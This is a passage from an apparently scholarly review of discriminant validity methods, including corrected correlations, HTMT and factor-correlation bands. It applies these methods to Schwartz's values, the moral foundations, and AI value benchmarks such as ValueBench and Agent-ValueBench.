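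This design gave 20 combinations of model and description. For each, Zhang and colleagues tested six traits with three pairs of methods, making 360 tests. The correlation between different methods for the same trait averaged .73. This correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79%, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. In two other datasets, with personas built from anonymous users' chatbot conversations, the mean correlations were .69 and .61, and all three conditions held in 75% and 63% of tests.

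Pass rates varied widely between traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets. In the main dataset, creative imagination met the second criterion in only 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that part of the agreement between its scores comes from shared method variance. That can't fully explain the results, because a trait fails the second criterion when the correlation between its scores is lower than correlations between measures that share neither a trait nor a method. Creative imagination may be hard to measure in this way, or it may overlap with intellectual curiosity, which belongs to the same broad trait of open-mindedness.

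There are two reasons to be careful with the 68%. In a fifth of the combinations, the description stated the person's traits outright, which makes consistent answers much easier to give. For example, agreement between the self-ratings and the choices for creative imagination was .91 with these descriptions but only .48 to .59 with the others. The same language model also completed all three procedures, so the methods were less independent than a classmate's rating and a word-association test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared response style could inflate the agreement. Their one partly independent check uses online votes by fans on the personalities of these 75 people. The votes correlated on average .62 with the self-ratings, .57 with the choices and .52 with the open-ended answers. The agreement across methods is therefore not just a result of the model's response style, but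 the true agreement is probably below .73.

### Tests based on factors

Many studies use only one method, so researchers can't build such a matrix and usually rely on confirmatory factor analysis instead. They state in advance which items belong to which factor, and software estimates how strongly each item reflects its factor (the item's loading) and how strongly the factors correlate. The factor correlation is another estimate of the corrected correlation, because the model separates the noise in each item from the factor.

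Fornell and Larcker proposed a widely used rule for judging the result in 1981. It starts with the average variance extracted, or AVE. For standardised scores,

AVE = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²) / k,

where λ₁ to λₖ are the loadings of the k items. Two measures pass if the AVE of each exceeds the square of the factor correlation.

Rönkkö and Cho give two examples of this rule working badly. In the first, all the items have loadings of .72, so both AVEs are .52. The factors correlate at .75, and the pair fails because the squared correlation, .56, is above the AVEs, although most researchers would consider the factors distinct. In the second, all the loadings are .92, so both AVEs are .85. The factors correlate at .91, and the pair passes because the squared correlation, .83, is below the AVEs, although most researchers would probably worry about this pair.

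The rule goes wrong because the AVE is the average reliability of single items, while the factor correlation has already had that noise removed. The rule therefore compares the quality of the items with the closeness of the constructs, and noisy items make two constructs look too close. Few published studies fail it, though, because researchers often compare the AVE with the square of the observed correlation instead. With three items per scale, the first example would have an observed correlation of about .57, whose square is only .33, so the pair would pass easily.

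A newer alternative is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares the correlations between items of different measures with those between items of the same measure:

HTMT = mean correlation between measures / √(mean correlation within measure 1 × mean correlation within measure 2).

Suppose a caution benchmark and a prudence benchmark have two items each. The caution items correlate at .50 with each other, and the prudence items at .45. The four correlations between a caution item and a prudence item are .36, .38, .40 and .42, with a mean of .39. The ratio is .39 / √(.50 × .45), or .82.

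Despite its name, HTMT involves only one method, and Rönkkö and Cho prove that it is Spearman's correction with standardised alpha. In the example, the total scores on the two benchmarks correlate .53 and their alphas are .67 and .62, so Spearman's correction gives .53 / √(.67 × .62), which is again .82. HTMT therefore has the same bias when some items reflect the construct much better than others. *HTMT2 an improved criterion for assessing discriminant validity* introduces a version that reduces this bias, but only when all the items correlate positively, a condition that a single badly written prompt can violate.

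Rönkkö and Cho recommend using the factor correlation together with its 95% confidence interval, and basing the verdict on the upper end of the interval. For a positive correlation the bands are:

- **Below .80:** no evidence of a problem.
- **.80 to just under .90:** a marginal problem. It is probably safe to treat the measures as distinct.
- **.90 to just under 1:** a moderate problem. Researchers should check earlier studies of the same constructs or measures before they interpret the results.
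- **1 or above:** a severe problem. The data cannot tell the two measures apart.

For example, a factor correlation of .82 with a standard error of .03 has an upper limit of about .82 + 1.96 × .03, or .88, which is a marginal problem. With a standard error of .05, the limit is .92, which is a moderate problem.

A test may suggest that two measures are not distinct because the constructs overlap or because the sample is too small. Rönkkö and Cho simulated constructs with a true correlation of .70. The upper limit of the correlation's confidence interval reached .90 in 41% of samples with 50 subjects, but in less than 2% of samples with 1,000. A study of only a few dozen language models, many of them closely related, would be prone to the same error of treating distinct constructs as overlapping.

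The estimate also depends on a correct factor model. If some prudence items partly measure caution and the model assumes that they don't, the extra agreement inflates the estimated correlation between the constructs. In simulations with a true correlation of .70, the estimate rose to .82 with a few such items and to .89 with more. It returned to about .70 when the model allowed for the overlap. A high factor correlation may therefore come from a few badly chosen items.

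Some researchers test whether the correlation could be exactly 1. They fit the model once with the correlation free and once with it fixed at 1, and call the constructs distinct if the fixed version fits significantly worse. With enough subjects, even a correlation of .98 passes this test, although few people would care about such a small difference from 1. Rönkkö and Cho think it is better to fix the correlation at a value that would be worrying, such as .90, and see whether the data rule it out.

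### Why no single cutoff works

The bands also have cutoffs, but Rönkkö and Cho present them as guidelines that researchers can adjust with reason. They took .80 and .90 from existing practice, in which researchers almost always regarded correlations above .90 as a problem and rarely objected to those below .80. Le and colleagues based their conclusion about job satisfaction and organisational commitment on a corrected correlation of .91, whereas researchers in a 1991 study estimated the same correlation at .78 and saw no problem.

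Researchers disagree about correlations between those values. The researchers who found a correlation of .83 between self-esteem and optimism accepted the two as distinct, while Credé and colleagues criticised grit and conscientiousness as redundant at .84. A cutoff of .835 would fit both judgments, but nobody could justify it. Simulations can't justify it either, because they can measure how often a cutoff gives the wrong answer only after someone has decided which true correlations are too high.

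How to interpret a correlation also depends on what researchers already know about the constructs. According to Rönkkö and Cho, biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99 in a population, yet one is bodily and the other psychological, and they have different causes and consequences. They also imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below it, each showing zero when out of range. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate only about .45. Two honesty benchmarks could correlate weakly for the same reason if one were so easy that only weak models made mistakes and the other so hard that only strong models scored any points.

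When a correlation is worryingly high, Rönkkö and Cho suggest checking first whether the definitions overlap, then whether the factor model fits, and finally who was in the sample. The mix of people in a sample can produce a correlation by itself. For example, height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages because both increase with age. Model size could have the same effect in AI, since *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that factors extracted from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

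### Comparing relations with other variables

Besides testing how two measures relate to each other, researchers can compare how each relates to a third variable. If caution and prudence are the same construct, both should have the same correlation with any third variable, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests, apart from measurement error. Similarly, in Rönkkö and Cho's model, two perfectly correlated factors must have equal correlations with every other factor.

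Anything short of a perfect correlation leaves a surprising amount of room for differences. If X and Y are the two measures and Z is the third variable, the correlation between Y and Z must lie within

r(XY) × r(XZ) ± √((1 − r(XY)²) × (1 − r(XZ)²)).

Suppose caution and prudence correlate .90 after correction, and caution correlates .50 with refusing harmless requests. The correlation between prudence and refusals can then be anything from .07 to .83. If caution and prudence correlate .98, the range is still .32 to .66. The range shrinks to a single value, .50, only when caution and prudence correlate perfectly.

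Two measures that correlate at .90 can still relate differently to a third variable, because 19% of the variance in each measure is unshared and the third variable may depend mostly on that part. For example, a caution benchmark and a second benchmark might both consist largely of prompts where a good answer includes a warning, while the caution benchmark also has a few prompts where a model can score by refusing to answer. Those few prompts would barely affect the correlation between the benchmarks, but they could account for most of the correlation between caution scores and refusals.

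A clear difference in how two measures correlate with other variables is good evidence that they are not interchangeable. Similar correlations are weaker evidence that the measures are interchangeable, since they could still correlate differently with a variable that nobody has examined. When two benchmarks with the same name predict different outcomes, the comparison can also reveal a jingle, meaning that one name is being used for different constructs.

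A related test asks whether one measure helps to predict the outcome once the other is known. In a regression, adding Y to X increases the share of explained variance by

(r(YZ) − r(XY) × r(XZ))² / (1 − r(XY)²).

With the same correlations of .90 between caution and prudence and .50 between caution and refusals, prudence adds nothing to the prediction of refusals if it correlates .45 with them. If that correlation is .40, prudence explains about an additional 1% of the variance in refusals. If it is .20, prudence explains an additional 33%, even though it is a worse predictor by itself, because it now serves to subtract the part of the caution score that is unrelated to refusals. How well a measure predicts an outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether it adds to the prediction from another measure.

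Measurement error can make a duplicate measure look useful. Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same construct, each with a reliability of .80, and the construct has a true correlation of .60 with an outcome. One benchmark explains 28.8% of the variance in the outcome, and the two together explain 32.0%. The second adds 3.2 percentage points because combining the two reduces measurement error. A researcher with a large sample would find that increase statistically significant and might mistake it for evidence of a second construct. Factor models that correct for measurement error reduce this risk.

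The choice of outside variable also matters. If it comes from the judge model that scored caution but not prudence, caution will have an unfair advantage. Ideally, the variable comes from a procedure that neither benchmark uses, such as recording what the models did in actual use.

The methods differ in the data they require and in the mistakes they can catch:

| Method | What it needs | Error it can detect |
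|---|---|---|
| Correlation corrected for unreliability | Scores on both measures from the same subjects, and a suitable reliability for each measure | Jangle, when differently named measures correlate close to 1; jingle, when measures with the same name correlate weakly |
| Multitrait-multimethod matrix | At least two constructs, each measured by the same two or more methods | Jingle, jangle and method effects |
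| Fornell-Larcker rule | Scores on individual items and a factor model | Jangle, but with many false alarms when items are noisy |
| Heterotrait-monotrait ratio | Scores on individual items that reflect their constructs about equally well | Jangle |
| Factor correlation with confidence interval | Scores on individual items, a factor model that fits, and a large sample | Jangle, with an indication of how uncertain the verdict is |
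| Relations with outside variables | A third variable, preferably measured by a different procedure | Jingle, when measures with the same name relate to it differently; a mistaken claim of redundancy, when differently named measures do |

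## Do theories of human values overlap?

AI researchers who need a list of values to test often take it from one of two psychological theories, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values or Moral Foundations Theory. Critics of each theory have argued that people's questionnaire answers don't support all of its distinctions between values. The two lists may also overlap, and a few studies have examined this by giving the same people both questionnaires.

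### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz introduced his theory in 1992 with ten values. He derived them from people's biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, matters because people can't interact smoothly or hold a group together unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, define each value by its core goal:

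| Higher-order group | Value | Core goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might harm others or violate norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
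| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success through competence, by social standards |
| Self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
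| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

The ten values form a circumplex, a circle on which neighbouring values have similar motivations and opposite values conflict. The table follows the order of the circle, with self-direction next to universalism. Conformity and tradition share a slice. Power and achievement are neighbours because people who seek personal success often gain social standing. Achievement is far from benevolence because pursuing success can get in the way of helping others.

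Davidov and colleagues compare the circle to the continuum of colours and call its division into ten values "an arbitrary convenience". Researchers could reasonably divide it into broader or narrower values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided it into 19 in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. For example, they split power into dominance over people and control of resources, and made humility, previously part of tradition, a separate value.

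Each version of the theory has its own questionnaires. The original Schwartz Value Survey names values, such as "social justice" or "obedient", and asks people how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. The 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes different people, such as someone who likes to be the leader, and asks about each, "How much like you is this person?" The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version with three descriptions for universalism and two for every other value. A revised Portrait Values Questionnaire covers the 19 values.

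### Can neighbouring values be told apart?

In 2002 and 2003, 39,596 people in 20 countries completed the 21-item version. Davidov and colleagues fitted a factor model with ten values to the answers from each country. In every country, at least two pairs of values were so strongly associated that the model could not separate them. Merging such pairs left eight distinct values in eight countries, but only five in Greece, Hungary and Slovenia. Power merged with achievement in 19 countries, conformity with tradition in 19, and universalism with benevolence in 12. The researchers merged all three pairs in their joint model of the 20 countries, which left seven values.

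They argue that these results are consistent with the theory, because items from neighbouring values should mix on a continuum. Of the 61 mergers in the separate countries, 59 joined neighbours. The other two were both in Hungary, where security merged with universalism and hedonism with self-direction. Only about a quarter of the 45 possible pairs are neighbours, so random merging would have joined neighbours in about 16 cases. This comparison somewhat favours the theory, because the same three pairs recur in many countries.

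Schwartz's theory arranges ten values in a circle and predicts that neighbours will be more closely related than distant values. Overlap between neighbours is therefore easier to reconcile with the circle than with a division into ten separate values. The theory doesn't specify how closely neighbours should correlate, so a correlation of .60 between power and achievement would fit it as well as one of .95. At .95, separate scores for power and achievement would mostly give the same information twice.

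A different analysis of the same survey did find ten values, using multidimensional scaling, which draws a map with similar items close together. In 15 of the 20 countries, Schwartz could divide the map into a region for each value. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz’ Human Values Scale?*, object that the boundaries on such maps are arbitrary. They add that other researchers who applied the same method to the survey's raw answers could not confirm the theory.

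Knoppen and Saris think the survey's choice of items made the values look inseparable. In the British data, the two power items, one about wanting to be rich and the other about wanting respect and obedience, correlated only .31 with each other. They correlated more strongly with the two achievement items, at .42 on average, and the achievement items correlated .59 with each other. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is therefore .42 / √(.31 × .59), or about .98. It is high largely because the two power items have little in common.

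To test this explanation, Knoppen and Saris used answers to the full 40-item questionnaire from two samples of German students, with 397 and 321 people. They estimated the correlation between each pair of values with items meant to match the survey's selection, and again after replacing some of them with more similar items from the same questionnaire:

| Pair | Survey, 20 countries | Students, survey's selection | Students, other items |
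|---|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | .94 | .89 and .84 | .56 and .52 |
| Conformity and tradition | .97 | 1.00 and 1.00 | .53 and .52 |
| Universalism and benevolence | .95 | .71 and .68 | .60 and .56 |

The case is strongest for power. Among the students, the item about being rich reflected achievement much more than power, and replacing it with an item about being the leader kept the measure recognisably about power. But Knoppen and Saris concede that their replacement items for universalism measure only equality, and those for tradition only humility. For these two values, Knoppen and Saris made the values easier to distinguish partly by changing what the items measured.

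The students' results also don't fully reproduce the survey's. The survey measured tradition with one portrait about customs and one about modesty, but the student items meant to match them were about religion and customs. For universalism and benevolence, the survey's selection of items gave a correlation of only about .70 among the students, even though Germany was one of the 12 countries where the two values had to be merged. The choice of items therefore doesn't explain all of their overlap. Students may distinguish the two values more sharply than the general public, or the survey's rewording of some portraits may have made a difference.

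*Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2012) reports that the full 40-item questionnaire has the same problem as the short version. The paper proposes using the full questionnaire to measure 15 narrower values, which had good discriminant validity. This suggests that a shorter list of values does not always have less overlap. A broad value such as universalism contains equality, tolerance and care for nature, and a test with one item for each may measure none of them well. Separate scores for the three can be easier to distinguish from benevolence than a single combined score.

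Later evidence partly supports the longer list of 19 values. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested 32 language versions of the revised questionnaire on 53,472 people. It measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two others in most groups. However, reliability alone doesn't show that the values are distinct.

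Whether to merge two neighbouring values also depends on the population. Davidov and colleagues found that the same items could measure the seven remaining values in all 20 countries, but that the correlations among those values differed between countries. Merging two values may therefore make sense in Greece but lose a useful distinction in Sweden.

### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory covers only moral judgment, whereas Schwartz's list also includes goals that need not be moral, such as pleasure and excitement. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 to explain why moral judgments vary so much across cultures yet draw on similar concerns. The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and the other three are "binding"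 ones, which hold groups together. Authority covers respect for both leaders and traditions, and purity concerns bodily and spiritual contamination.

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. The other half ask how much respondents agree with moral statements. In 2011, its developers reported that five factors fitted the answers better than one or two. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, a 2023 revision of the theory and questionnaire by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, acknowledges that later studies in several countries also found that five factors fitted better than one or two, but that the five-factor model's fit was well below conventional thresholds. A British study instead proposed two factors, "compassion" and "traditionalism". The questionnaire's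 reliability was often below .70, especially in more diverse samples.

Critics also complained that the theory neglected equality and that "fairness" covered more than one idea. If two colleagues earn a bonus but one did most of the work, either an equal split or a split by effort could be called fair. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution). Their new questionnaire has 36 items, six for each foundation.

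Answers from 3,902 people in 19 countries are good evidence that "fairness" had been one name for two constructs, equality and proportionality. The correlation between the two averaged only .21, and ranged from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. With the other foundations held constant, people who scored higher on equality tended to be more left-wing, while those who scored higher on proportionality tended to be more right-wing.

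Atari and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 1,410 people, most of them American. Scores on the old fairness scale correlated more strongly with the new scale for care (.45) than with those for equality (.33) or proportionality (.20). A researcher who used the old scale to study beliefs about distributing money may have been measuring compassion as much as support for equality or proportionality.

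Evidence for the other distinctions is mixed. Atari and colleagues report good results on the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers commonly ask for at least .90 or .95. An exploratory model, which allows every item to reflect several foundations, scored .979. A stricter confirmatory model across the 19 countries scored .896, just below the lower threshold. Some items also reflected the wrong foundation. An item about the loyalty of a sports team's members loaded more strongly on authority (.36) than on loyalty (.10), and one about treating the body like a temple reflected authority more than purity.

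Loyalty and authority are especially hard to separate. Among the 1,410 people who took both questionnaires, new loyalty scores correlated .70 with old loyalty scores and .67 with old authority scores. After correction for unreliability, the correlations are .83 and .81, so loyalty barely passes this part of Campbell and Fiske's test.

Overlap among the moral foundations varies between groups of people, as it does for Schwartz's values. In American data, care and equality cluster together, apart from the other four foundations. But Atari and colleagues found two clusters in only three of their 19 countries (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru), and in Peru equality clustered with purity. In the other 16 countries, all six foundations formed one cluster. Overlap also differs by political group. *Conservatives moral foundations are more densely connected than liberals’ moral foundations*, by Turner-Zwinkels,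 Johnson and colleagues, bases its finding on three samples from the United States and New Zealand. Researchers who merge foundations because they correlate among conservatives could lose distinctions that matter among liberals.

Some psychologists reject the whole list. Kurt Gray and his colleagues, for example, argue that all moral judgment is about harm, which would make the foundations different names for one concern. The near-zero correlation between equality and proportionality in several countries is hard to explain if people simply have more or less of a single moral concern. But it doesn't refute Gray's view, because two people who care only about harm could still disagree about whether unequal pay or unrewarded effort causes more of it.

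### Comparing values with foundations

Judging by their definitions, the values in one theory might correspond to the foundations in the other. Universalism and benevolence involve concern for other people, as the individualizing foundations do, and tradition, conformity and security resemble the binding foundations. In *Basic value orientations and moral foundations*, Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that corresponding values and foundations would share genetic influences as well as correlate in people's scores. Shared genetic influences would be evidence that the correlation isn't only a product of similar questionnaires. But they wouldn't prove that a value and a foundation are the same property, since the same genes can affect many traits.

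A meta-analysis of five large cross-cultural samples (32,492 people in total) confirmed the broad pattern. Self-transcendence (versus self-enhancement) was associated with the individualizing foundations, and conservation (versus openness to change) with the binding ones. The analysis also tested whether each theory predicted differences in moral variables that the other did not, and the results supported treating values and foundations as distinct constructs. Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?*, a summary of another meta-analysis, reports that the strength of the links depends on the context in which people live.

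More detailed comparisons are less tidy. Atari and colleagues correlated their six foundations with groups of items from the Schwartz Value Survey. The bold figures are the correlations they had predicted in advance:

| Schwartz items | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | **.50** | .13 | .35 | .39 | .48 | .39 |
| Social justice, equality | .51 | **.29** | .23 | .11 | .09 | .12 |
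| Success | .09 | .01 | **.22** | .37 | .42 | .31 |
| Loyalty, national and family security | .32 | −.03 | .39 | **.50** | .58 | .40 |
| Tradition, obedience, social order, respect, authority | .12 | .15 | .33 | .71 | **.76** | .68 |
| Clean, devout, spiritual, self-discipline | .21 | .22 | .25 | .53 | .60 | **.72** |

All six predicted correlations were positive and statistically significant. In three of the six rows, however, a different foundation had a higher correlation than the predicted one. Relative to others, people who valued social justice and equality scored higher on care than on the equality foundation, possibly because four of the six equality items are about everyone having the same money or income, which many supporters of social justice don't demand. The table is therefore better evidence that the two theories are related than that each foundation has a counterpart among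 Schwartz's values.

Part of the agreement may also arise because some respondents rate almost everything as important, which raises the correlations among all the scores. Davidov and colleagues consider it crucial to correct for this habit when relating Schwartz's values to other variables. The habit could help explain why benevolence correlated almost as strongly with authority (.48) as with care (.50). But it can't be the whole explanation, since social justice and equality correlated only .09 with authority.

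Atari and colleagues also tested whether their new questionnaire improved predictions made with the old one. Across 18 outcomes, including these six groups of Schwartz items, it increased the explained variance by an average of 13.7%. Some of this gain may have come from adding 36 items, which reduces noise. The test also compared two versions of the same theory, so it can't show whether foundations predict anything that Schwartz's values don't.

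The authority foundation is the clearest candidate for a jangle between the two theories. It correlated .76 with the items on tradition, obedience, social order, respect and authority, and correcting for noise in the authority score alone raises this to .81. The wording is also very similar, as the foundation's items praise traditional values, obedience to parents and respect for authority. Anyone who reports a high authority score as a separate finding from high tradition and conformity scores would need evidence that the answers differ by more than wording and noise can explain.

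## Why do AI benchmarks name so many values?

Many AI benchmarks now include both Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, and some add dozens of other questionnaires from psychology. The number of named values has grown mostly because researchers combine questionnaires in this way, and rarely because evidence showed that a new name refers to a new property.

### From five traits to 453 dimensions

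*ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists 22 earlier projects on psychological traits in language models. Twenty of them covered 20 traits or fewer, and half of those covered five or fewer, usually the Big Five or the five moral foundations. The other two are ValueEval (2023), which pairs arguments with the values behind them and has 54 values, mostly from Schwartz's theory, and PsychoBench (2024), which has 69 traits from 13 questionnaires. ValueBench has 453 "value dimensions" from 44 questionnaires, although its table of sources has 46 questionnaires and 586 entries. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from counting repeated names once.

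Later lists vary widely in length. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) scores 33 models on four value systems with 27 dimensions in total: Schwartz's ten values, five moral foundations, six values from a system that other researchers developed for language models, and six kinds of safety risk, such as toxicity. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 332 dimensions from 28 questionnaires. *ABench* (2026) has 158 values.

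Other recent lists are shorter than ValueBench's. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has eight, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) condenses 242 questions from the World Values Survey into Schwartz's ten values.

### How ValueBench scores a model

Earlier tests usually asked a model to rate how far it agreed with a statement about itself. Models often refused, or replied that an AI has no such traits. Ren and colleagues wanted to know what a model would tell a user who came to it for advice, since people already use chatbots as tutors, therapists and companions. Their procedure has four steps:

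1. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, rewrites each questionnaire item as a yes-or-no question from someone seeking advice. "I dislike unpredictable situations" becomes "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?"
2. The model under test answers in its own words, using no more than 50 of them.
3. GPT-4 Turbo reads the question and the answer, and rates the answer from 0 (no) to 10 (yes).
4. The researchers average the ratings for each value. If an item expresses the opposite of the value, they first subtract its rating from 10.

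Suppose four items measure a value, and a model's answers are rated 2, 3, 1 and 8. If the last item is reverse-scored, its 8 becomes a 2, and the model's score for the value is 2.0.

A sociology student checked GPT-4 Turbo's judgments on 100 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question. They agreed on which answer was closer to "yes" in 80% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ren and colleagues concede that the rewriting may add noise and bias, because psychologists validated the original items on people.

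They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two versions of Llama-2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. These models are long out of date, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the list of values still matters because Dong and colleagues built their own list by the same method and from many of the same questionnaires.

### Two names for the same low score?

ValueBench takes "Discomfort with Ambiguity" from two questionnaires on the need for closure (the desire for a definite answer). It takes "Uncertainty Avoidance" from Geert Hofstede's Value Survey Module, a questionnaire for comparing national cultures. Ren and colleagues note that all six models scored low on both, and conclude that the models accept ambiguity and uncertainty. The two names also have similar meanings, so the pair looks like a jangle.

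ValueBench also has a second "Uncertainty Avoidance" scale, from consumer research, and a "Risk Taking" scale from a questionnaire on personality disorders:

| Model | Discomfort with Ambiguity (1993) | Discomfort with Ambiguity (2000) | Uncertainty Avoidance (Hofstede) | Uncertainty Avoidance (consumer) | Risk Taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.67 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 4.29 | 2.6 |
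| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.67 | 3.25 | 1.50 | 4.71 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4.56 | 4.75 | 3.00 | 4.41 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.44 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5.06 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 5.24 | 1.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.11 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 5.41 | 2.2 |

Similar averages are weak evidence that two scales measure the same construct. The models scored about as low on Risk Taking as on Hofstede's Uncertainty Avoidance, though the two are nearly opposites. An average also depends on how easy the questions are to agree with. GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.2, 5.0, 8.3 and 10.0 for "Achievement" on four different questionnaires.

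A better test is whether models that score higher on one scale also score higher on the other, but six models are too few to show this reliably. Hofstede's Uncertainty Avoidance correlates .81 with the 1993 version of Discomfort with Ambiguity and .74 with the 2000 version. The 95% confidence interval for the .81 runs from about 0 to .98. Taken at face value, the same data would also show that the two scales called "Uncertainty Avoidance" are negatively related (−.56) and that the two versions of Discomfort with Ambiguity are only weakly related (.34). The sample is weaker because the six models come from three developers, two from each.

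Hofstede's scale has only four questions, so one changed answer can move a model's score by up to 2.5 points, which is more than the 1.75-point range across all six models. Every question also went through the same rewriting and the same judge, so there could be a method effect. A model that habitually tells worried users to relax would score low on both discomfort with ambiguity and avoidance of uncertainty.

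Dong and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 14 newer models. They gave each agent tasks in which two values conflict, and a judge model scored how far its actions followed each value, again from 0 to 10. The benchmark defines the 1993 and 2000 versions of Discomfort with Ambiguity identically. Yet scores ranged from 7.1 to 8.9 on one and from 2.1 to 5.3 on the other, and the two correlated at −.22. Uncertainty Avoidance correlated at .43 with the 1993 version and −.30 with the 2000 version. The definitions and the models were the same, so the gap must come from the tasks and how the judge scored them. If scores for one definition differ this much between two sets of tasks, they can't show whether a value with another name is the same construct.

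A further difficulty is that Hofstede's dimension describes societies, while the need for closure describes individuals. *Agent-ValueBench* defines the dimension as the extent to which members of a society's institutions and organisations feel threatened by uncertain or ambiguous situations. Patterns among countries need not hold among the people in them. For example, countries with strict building codes might have more anxious citizens on average, even if people who support strict codes are no more anxious than their neighbours. Questions about rules and anxiety would then measure one dimension of countries but two separate traits of individuals.

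Hofstede's national dimension describes countries, and a language model is neither a country nor a sample of citizens. Even a near-perfect correlation across hundreds of models would therefore show only that the two sets of reworded questions work alike for models, not that the national dimension is the same as a person's dislike of ambiguity.

### Traits, beliefs and symptoms under one label

Ren and colleagues define values as concepts or beliefs about desirable end states or behaviour that apply across situations. Much of their list doesn't fit this definition. It includes personality traits, such as sociability, and general beliefs about the world, such as "Fate Determinism", the belief that people can't change their fate. It also includes cognitive styles, such as a tendency to notice how an object relates to its surroundings. The questionnaire on personality disorders adds "Self Harm",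 "Health Anxiety" and "Cognitive Problems", which covers memory loss and confusion.

Of the 586 entries in the table of sources, 291 come from questionnaires that Ren and colleagues classify at least partly as general value theory. Most of those questionnaires supply only names and definitions, with no items for scoring a model. Of the 357 entries whose questionnaires supply items, only 62 (17%) come from value theory. Adding the moral foundations, which Ren and colleagues classify under social beliefs, raises the share to 20%.

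Ren and colleagues defend the unusual entries by arguing that a low score on an undesirable trait can reveal a value, so that a low score on self-harm indicates how much someone prioritises self-preservation. They also admit that a few dimensions are closer to descriptions of a person's state, but argue that these can indicate other values. The first argument is plausible for self-harm but fails for memory loss, because a forgetful person may care a lot about remembering things.

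Putting all these entries under "value" invites a jingle fallacy about the whole category. A reader may assume that anything true of values in Schwartz's sense, such as that people rank them and trade them off, is also true of every entry. Dong and colleagues build this assumption into their scoring. Their tasks set two dimensions from the same questionnaire against each other, and a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests, gives each dimension a strength θ such that

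probability that v beats u = θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ).

Ranking makes sense for benevolence and power, which can compete for priority. It makes much less sense for the 33 dimensions from the questionnaire on personality disorders, which the benchmark ranks in the same way. For example, all 14 models scored 1.1 or less on Cognitive Problems. That probably shows that the agents could follow the task, which is a capability rather than a priority.

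### How the lists get longer

Benchmarks gain the most value names by importing whole questionnaires. Schwartz's theory alone accounts for 95 of the 332 dimensions in *Agent-ValueBench*. His ten values appear twice, once from each of two questionnaires. The benchmark also counts each of the 56 items in the Schwartz Value Survey as a dimension, so "Social Justice" is listed separately from "Universalism", the value it helps to measure. "Self-Transcendence" is also a separate dimension, although it is defined as the average of universalism and benevolence.

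About 50 of the 332 entries repeat a name from another questionnaire. Some are duplicates, such as the six need-for-closure dimensions, which appear twice with the same definitions. Others are jingles, which share a name but differ in meaning. For example, "Authority" is the right to lead or command in Schwartz's survey, but deference to legitimate authorities in the newer moral foundations questionnaire. Dong and colleagues remove values with overlapping meanings before they write tasks, but they compare pairs only within a questionnaire, so this step can't catch duplicates between questionnaires.

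*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses seven existing questionnaires, on subjects from personality to sadistic impulses, and keeps their scores separate. This avoids a meaningless total but leaves each questionnaire's names for what it measures unchanged.

Researchers also split broad values to cover them more fully. *ABench* starts from 16 core values, including benevolence, integrity and harmony, drawn from official frameworks and sociological literature. It divides these into 158 narrower ones, up to four levels deep, on the grounds that abstract values are hard to test directly. Similarly, Schwartz's ten values grew to 20 and then to the 54 in ValueEval. Splitting can improve measurement, as it did when Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz measured 15 narrower values instead of ten. But they had people's answers to show that the narrower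 values were distinct, and a top-down division lacks that evidence until someone tests it.

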